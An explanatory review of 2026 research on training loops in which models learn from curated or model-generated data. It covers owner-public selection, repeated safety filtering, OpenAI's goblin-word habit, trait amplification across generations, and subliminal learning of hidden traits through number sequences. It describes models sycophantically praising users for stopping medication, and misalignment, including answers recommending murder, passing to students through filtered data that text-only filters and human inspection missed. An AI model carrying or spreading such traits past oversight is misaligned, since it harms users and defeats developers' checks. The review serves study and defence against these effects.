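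### The Alignment Game: an owner and the public

Developers and users both select what a model learns from, and they may want different things. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, study a loop in which a model's owner first selects outputs and trains the next model on them. The public then selects from the new model's outputs by sharing or upvoting them, and these go into the data for the next round. Over time, the original data becomes a negligible share of the total. What survives depends on the two sides' favourites, meaning the outputs that each scores highest:

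- If the two sides have the same favourites, only those survive. Agreement makes variety disappear faster.
- If their favourites overlap, only the outputs that both rank top survive. Anything that just one side loves disappears.
- If they have no favourites in common, only the owner's survive, and among those only the ones the public likes best.

The third result is open to doubt. If both filters reweight outputs as in Ferbach and colleagues' formula, each round multiplies an output's weight by e^(owner's score) · e^(public's score). This equals e^(sum of the scores), so the order of the filters makes no difference. Suppose the owner scores outputs A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.8, and the public scores them at 0, 1 and 0.8. C wins with a total of 1.6, although the owner prefers A and the public prefers B. The owner's advantage seems to come from a separate assumption that each new model exactly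 matches the owner's selection.

The experiments do not settle this. In one, GPT-2 generated sentences for a public that preferred five or six words and an owner that preferred fewer. The sentences ended up around four words long, but the paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. The result would be a win for the owner only if the second range is correct.

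Falahati and colleagues also prove that, when the two sides' favourites differ, this kind of loop cannot have all three of these properties:

- Coverage: outputs that only the owner favours and outputs that only the public favours both keep a lasting share.
- Symmetric influence: swapping the two sides' preferences would not change the outcome.
- Independence from the start: the outcome does not depend on what the first model happened to produce.

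The paper concludes that designers must choose which of the three properties to give up. But coverage is lost in both of the cases it analyses where favourites differ, so this mechanism loses variety whatever designers decide about the other two properties.

The proof also assumes that the original data becomes negligible. If every round includes enough real data, Wei and colleagues' system stays varied and reaches the same outcome from any starting point. But that outcome then depends heavily on whoever chooses the real data.

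### Two models that train on each other's output

More selection by users brings a single model closer to their preferences but reduces its variety. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when two models train on each other's output, more selection may not bring them closer to those preferences. A change that users like in one model can alter the other, whose output then undoes the improvement when the first model trains on it.

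In their worked example, one model writes captions and another draws pictures. The pair has a balance point at which more selection lowers the caption model's score. But repeated retraining would never reach that point, because each full exchange between the models multiplies one of the deviations from it by about −1.64, so that deviation grows and changes sign each time.

A simpler example with invented numbers does reach a steady state. Suppose users select captions that are more accurate but less detailed, so that each round of selection adds 1 to accuracy and subtracts 1 from detail. The picture model draws vaguer pictures from vaguer captions. The next captions therefore start with half of any lost detail still missing, and with accuracy lower by 0.75 for each unit of detail lost. Earlier gains in accuracy do not carry over.

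| Change from the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +1.00 | +0.25 | −0.13 | −0.31 | −0.50 |
| Detail | −1.00 | −1.50 | −1.75 | −1.88 | −2.00 |

By the third round, the captions are less accurate than they were before selection began, but a developer who tested only the first round would conclude that selection worked.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two image generators, one whose users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool ones. They raised the share of selected images in the warm model's training data from 50 to 60 percent. This improved the warm model's score when at most 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it in a setting where that share was larger. Many of the extra selected images there probably reflected the other group's taste, which would help explain the lower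 score.

In another test, two copies of a small Qwen model were trained only on each other's data. One summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Their scores barely changed on their own tasks but rose on the other model's inputs. Testing a model only on its own task can therefore miss a substantial change in what it has learned.

The researchers describe these experiments as stress tests. They show that selection can backfire, but not how often it does in practice. The researchers also prove that if there is enough real data to keep the system stable, its preference scores differ from those of models trained only on real data by at most an amount proportional to the share of synthetic data.

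### Running a safety filter again and again

Losing variety is the aim when the unwanted content is harmful. Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes using the loop to clean pretraining data:

1. Train a model on the current collection of documents.
2. Have it score each document for harmfulness against a written constitution.
3. Delete the documents that score above a threshold.
4. Train a new model on the rest and repeat.

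The hope is that a model trained on cleaner text will also be a better filter. After the first round has removed slurs and open calls to violence, the next model might detect subtler material more easily because that material differs from its training data.

Young proves that repeated filtering must eventually stop changing the collection, because each round can only delete documents and there are finitely many of them. At that point, filtering with the model removes none of the documents it was trained on.

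This proof holds for any filter. A filter that deletes nothing reaches an end point immediately, and one that deletes everything reaches it after a single round. So Young claims only that the result is self-consistent, not that it matches human values.

A second argument for improvement is that repeated filtering can remove nearly all harmful documents even if the filter never gets better. If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after n rounds is (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero. This requires the filter to have some chance of catching every kind of harm.

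Suppose a collection contains 1,000 harmful documents, and the filter cannot recognise 200 of them. In each round, it removes half of the remaining harmful documents that it can recognise. The first round removes 400, or 40 percent, so Young's formula with p = 0.4 gives a much more hopeful forecast than what actually happens:

| Harmful documents left | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
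|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young's formula, p = 0.4 | 1,000 | 600 | 360 | 216 | 78 | 6 |
| Filter that cannot recognise 200 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 300 | 225 | 201 |

By round ten, almost all the remaining harm is the kind the filter misses, and the model accepts it. This is less dangerous than a blind spot in a loop where the model writes its own training data, because deleting documents cannot add new harmful ones. Repeating the filter is still worthwhile, since five rounds remove nearly twice as much as one, but it cannot replace a filter that detects the other 200.

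Young suggests that people could check the final collection by reading a sample, which is easier than interpreting a model's internal activity. This would find common problems but could easily miss rare ones. If the remaining 200 documents were in a collection of a million, a random sample of 1,000 would have only an 18 percent chance of including any of them. Reading documents one at a time would also miss harm that comes from combining several harmless-looking texts, and Young thinks repeated filtering may make this risk worse.

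The filter could also get worse. A model that has never read harmful text might not recognise it, in which case p would fall from round to round. Young considers this more likely for subtle material than for obvious abuse, but has no evidence either way. Keeping the first model as a second judge could guard against this.

Cleaning can remove useful text too, such as chemistry that serves both research and weapons. Young offers a limit on this loss based on how much useful text is also harmful. The limit is supposed to apply to any filtered collection, but it can't hold in general because a filter could delete useful documents that contain no harm.

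Young suggests comparing documents in pairs and giving the losers less weight instead of deleting them. Over many rounds, the differences in weight compound, as they do in preference selection. If one document keeps winning 60 percent of its comparisons and another 40 percent, the second document's weight falls to less than 2 percent of the first's after ten rounds.

Young lacked the resources to pretrain models and tested none of this. Young cites studies in which a single pass of filtering made models safer. The paper also notes that Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter data for Llama 3, which is one step of the loop. No one appears to have published a test with several deliberate rounds of filtering.

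## Habits and hidden traits passed between model generations

Young's filter would judge documents one at a time, but some habits look harmless in any single document and become a problem only when a model repeats them across many answers. For example, from GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models produced more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional personality.

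### Goblins in the GPT-5 series

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked OpenAI to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and no test score had dropped.

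The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time there was evidence of a cause. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) described a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

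OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach its models the Nerdy personality, rewarding responses in that style. The company then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the responses with either word. That figure measures how consistent the preference was, not how strong. Even a weak preference can compound over repeated selection, as in Ferbach and colleagues' formula.

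The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion during training. In an invented example, goblins might go from appearing in 1 in 100 Nerdy responses to 3 in 100, and from 1 in 10,000 other responses to 3 in 10,000. Training apparently made the words more likely everywhere.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

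1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain creature words.
3. The model uses those words more often in later training responses.
4. Developers reuse some of these responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Imitating them makes the model even more likely to use the words.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were justified.

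OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures. The instruction only hides the habit, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

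### Two possible routes to GPT-5.5

Creature words could have reached GPT-5.5 through the reward, reused responses, or both. The words became more common even without the Nerdy prompt, which is evidence that the habit spread during reinforcement learning. OpenAI gives no comparable measurement for the reused responses. It does not report what share of the fine-tuning examples contained creature words, which model wrote those examples, or how often GPT-5.5 used the words before and after each stage of training.

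Two more training runs could separate the causes. One would keep the reward but remove creature words from the fine-tuning data, and the other would keep the data but remove the reward. The main cause would be reused output if the model stopped mentioning goblins only in the first run, or the reward if it stopped only in the second.

A single case is also weak evidence of how often habits grow from one model to the next. OpenAI investigated this habit because it had become conspicuous, and habits that faded between models would have gone unnoticed.

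### How often traits grow

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this directly. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave models one of seven traits:

- a mystical, effusive tone, which they call bliss
- superstitious optimism, or "lucky"
- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- pessimism about the chipmaker NVIDIA's shares
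- misalignment, in the form of risky financial advice

The first model was fine-tuned on a small set of examples that showed a trait. In each later round, a model was trained on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first model's.

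They compared three kinds of training:

| Training | Starting point of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers (SFT) | Original model | Traits mostly held steady or faded |
| Imitating free-form documents | Original model | Traits grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO, preferring the latest model's answers to the original's | Latest model | Bliss and lucky grew strongly, misanthropy moderately, misalignment hardly at all |
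| The same DPO | Original model | Traits mostly did not grow |

When a trait did grow in the first two kinds of training, a small change in the setup could stop the growth. The lucky trait grew when the team planted it with 24 examples and drew 30 or 40 new ones per round, but when the team started with 26 examples, it had almost vanished by the sixth round. More data made traits more stable but did not make them grow. With enough examples, the bliss trait stayed about as strong for 20 rounds.

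Roe and colleagues also repeated SFT runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random choices. When they reused the same first model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, the trait grew again in 1 of 170. That figure makes growth look rarer than it is. With hopelessness, two extra examples could take the first model from barely showing the trait to showing it strongly, so many of the retrained models probably never acquired a trait that could grow.

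As a trait grew stronger, the writing usually got worse. One model with the "lucky" trait reached almost the maximum trait score by answering mostly in emojis, and models with the "hopeless" trait repeated apologies. With DPO, coherence scores mostly stayed high, but sentences became much shorter by the fourth round. Roe and colleagues call this trade-off between trait strength and writing quality a natural deterrent, since developers would notice a model that answers in emojis. Sycophancy was an exception even under SFT, where some of the amplified models remained fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

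A model trained to imitate its predecessor's behaviour usually falls a little short of it. If each round passes on 95 percent of a trait, a score of 60 drops to 57 and then to about 54. Each round of the DPO loop instead pushes the model towards its predecessor's answers and away from the original model's, with no fixed target, so a trait can keep growing. If it gains 5 points a round, a score of 60 rises to 65 and then to 70.

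Roe and colleagues attribute amplification mainly to continuing to train the latest model, but their results suggest that this is not enough by itself. Traits did not grow when one model kept training on its own documents without restarting, and hopelessness grew about as often in SFT runs that restarted as in those that did not. Growth was reliable only when the model kept its earlier training and learned from preferences that always pointed the same way.

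The Nerdy reward also pushed in one direction, so the growth of the goblins does not contradict these results. The comparison is loose, though, because Roe and colleagues used at most about a thousand examples per round, only single exchanges with Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, and no reward that favored answers with the trait over others.

### Traits in data that never mention them

Anyone who searched the training data for "goblin" could find the habit there. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that contains no reference to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, demonstrated this with number sequences:

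1. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of random numbers, and a filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and simple punctuation.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

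The student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time after training, compared with 12 percent before. Training on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal did not have this effect. Preferences for other animals and for trees passed on in the same way, and preferences also passed on through short Python programs.

Harmful behaviour could also pass from teacher to student. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. They then had it write number sequences and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10 percent of the time. The original GPT-4.1 never did, and students of well-behaved teachers did so less than 1 percent of the time.

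A more realistic version used step-by-step solutions to GSM8K problems. The filter removed every solution that had a wrong final answer or that GPT-4.1 judged even slightly suspicious, which eliminated 56 percent of the misaligned teacher's solutions. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time, including some that recommended murder.

### Why a shared starting point matters

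Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed reliably only between models with the same base. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, but according to an OpenAI developer, both started from the same initial parameters.

A toy model shows how a student can pick up a trait from unrelated data. Suppose the teacher and student each have two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0. A model's tendency to write a certain number is a + b, and its tendency to name owls is a. Training the teacher to name owls raises its a to 1, which also raises its tendency to write the number to 1. The student is then trained only to match that tendency to write the number. Ordinary training raises its a and b equally, to 0.5 each, so its tendency to name owls rises to 0.5 although it has seen nothing about owls. In a different model, where naming owls depended on a third parameter, the student could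 match the teacher on the number perfectly without becoming more likely to name owls.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for small steps of training. In the simplest case, let v be the teacher's change in parameters and let J record how much each output on the training data responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then change by Jv. If the student has the same starting parameters and learns to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to JᵀJv. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

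v · JᵀJv = |Jv|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore cannot point away from the teacher's change, whatever the data are about. If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, its J differs and the overlap can be positive, negative or zero. The theorem covers one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many, and it does not predict how much of the trait the student will pick up.

Later work found weaker transfer between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students from Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. They counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal was higher than in any control run:

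| Teacher and student | Share of students above all controls | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

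In every row, students beat the controls more often than chance would explain. A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. With bigger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student for cats, dogs or tigers.

Traits do not always transfer, even when the teacher and student share a base model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a much larger effect in Qwen than in Google's Gemma, and essentially none in Mistral AI's Ministral.

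### Ten generations of number sequences

These experiments each had one teacher and one student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through three "lineages", each a chain of ten students. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that named the owl, then had it write 30,000 continuations of number sequences. They kept only the continuations made up of digits, spaces and basic punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on them. Each student then wrote the numbers used to train the next fresh copy.

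They tested each model in two ways. First, they asked it 20 questions about choosing an animal, with three answers to each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. Second, they measured changes in its internal activity. For each teacher, they averaged the difference between its activity and the original model's, which gave a direction associated with the training on owls. A student's probe score measured how far its activity had moved in that direction. To avoid circularity, they scored each lineage with the directions from the other two teachers.

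| | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming owls, usual system prompt | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Probe score as a share of the teacher's, usual system prompt | 100% | 71–80% | 56–58% |
| Answers naming owls, empty system prompt | 80% | 1% | 0% |

The original Qwen model named owls in none of 300 answers, so the 21.1 percent rate clearly comes from the teacher's training. The biggest drop came in the first step, the only one in which the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the share of answers naming owls fell by about 10 percent of its value per generation on average, while the probe score fell much more slowly.

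With an empty system prompt, the students almost never named owls, even in the first generation, so a gradual decline across generations does not explain the result. The students had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and the behaviour seems to have become tied to it. The trace still remained in the tenth generation, when the probe score with the empty prompt was positive on all 20 questions, at about 27 percent of the teacher's score.

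A positive probe score is weak evidence by itself, because a meaningless direction built from two sets of questions about dolphins also scored positive. Vo and colleagues therefore tested whether the trace could produce the behaviour. They took the average difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation student and the original model, and added it to the original model's activity as it generated answers. The original model then named owls in 18.9 percent of answers to the empty prompt, although the students never named them with that prompt. When they repeated the procedure with a control lineage that had no owl training, the model named no owls.

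Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference would eventually disappear. The researchers fitted two curves to the share of answers naming owls. One declines towards zero and predicts about 9 percent in the twentieth generation, while the other levels off at about 23 percent. The second fitted slightly better, but the researchers collected only 60 answers per lineage in each generation, and they treat the levelling off as a hypothesis.

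The choice of lineages also limits the results. The team trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. All eight named owls every time, but the share of their number answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. The team chose two of the three seeds because a large share of their answers passed, so a randomly chosen teacher might transmit the preference for owls less strongly. When only 1.5 percent passed, about 440 examples remained, and the students did not pick up the preference. The experiment also covers only one harmless trait in one 7-billion-parameter model.

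### Does the effect depend on low-rank training?

Vo and colleagues trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to them. The correction to each table of parameters is the product of two thin tables, whose shared width is called the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

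Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends heavily on the LoRA rank. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9 percent of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the share was 1 percent with rank 2, 50 percent with rank 32 and 22 percent with rank 256. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also nearly disappeared with an empty system prompt, where wolves made up at most about 13 percent of answers. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable channel between models.

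However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they fine-tuned all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so low-rank training is not always necessary for transfer. It may still be necessary in larger models. If it is, the risk would be much smaller for developers who update the whole model.

### What a filter that reads only the text can miss

A filter can easily remove words for creatures, such as "goblin", once someone knows to look for them. Until then, GPT-2's difficulty score gives no reason to reject a good answer that uses such a word once.

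Subliminal traits are harder to detect, and using a stronger model to read the data may not help. Cloud and colleagues inspected the most common outputs by hand, asked GPT-4.1 to look for references to the trait, and put the data into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt to see whether its preferences changed. None of these methods reliably detected the trait, although GPT-4.1 nano acquired it when fine-tuned on the same data. A much smaller filter model is unlikely to do better by reading the examples.

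Some of the signal may only be visible across many examples. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher used each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. Training on these sequences produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. A filter that scores examples one at a time cannot detect a shift in these frequencies. Comparing the whole collection with numbers from an untreated model might reveal the shift, but would not show which trait it carries.

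The risk of passing on hidden traits also depends on which model wrote the data. In the Superfiltering experiments, OpenAI models wrote the answers for a Llama student, so the writer and student had different base models. In the second round of NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, the generator came from an earlier checkpoint of the student's pretraining run. This is closer to the conditions where traits pass most easily, though no one has reported a hidden trait there. Using different base models does not fully prevent this, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered, ordinary text. A filter model might also be a source of traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) cites evidence that traits can pass through the choice of examples.

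Testing the finished student catches some of what the filter misses, but Vo and colleagues' results show that a test with the wrong system prompt can detect nothing. The trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong trained students on data from teachers with 30 different preferences in each category, such as colours or cities. In 75 percent of cases, the student's preference for some other answer, often a similar one, rose more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. A teacher that liked emerald, for example, could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald, so a developer who tested only for emerald could underestimate what had passed on.

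One recent method looks for the trait in the student's parameters. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, have one teacher write several datasets on different tasks, and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. The tasks teach different skills, but the teacher's hidden trait should change every copy in much the same way. The method therefore looks for a direction in which the changes are consistent:

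trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ · (average change)

S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Suppose the average change is 5 in the direction of a coding skill, with a variance of 25, and 1 in the direction of the trait, with a variance of 0.01. The average points mostly towards coding, but dividing by the variance gives 0.2 for coding and 100 for the trait, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

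Developers can then exaggerate the change in that direction to identify the trait, or subtract it to remove the trait. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Egan and colleagues recovered hidden animal preferences without being told what to look for, and suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance. The method requires access to the parameters and several datasets from the same teacher. It also returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so someone has to check what it does.
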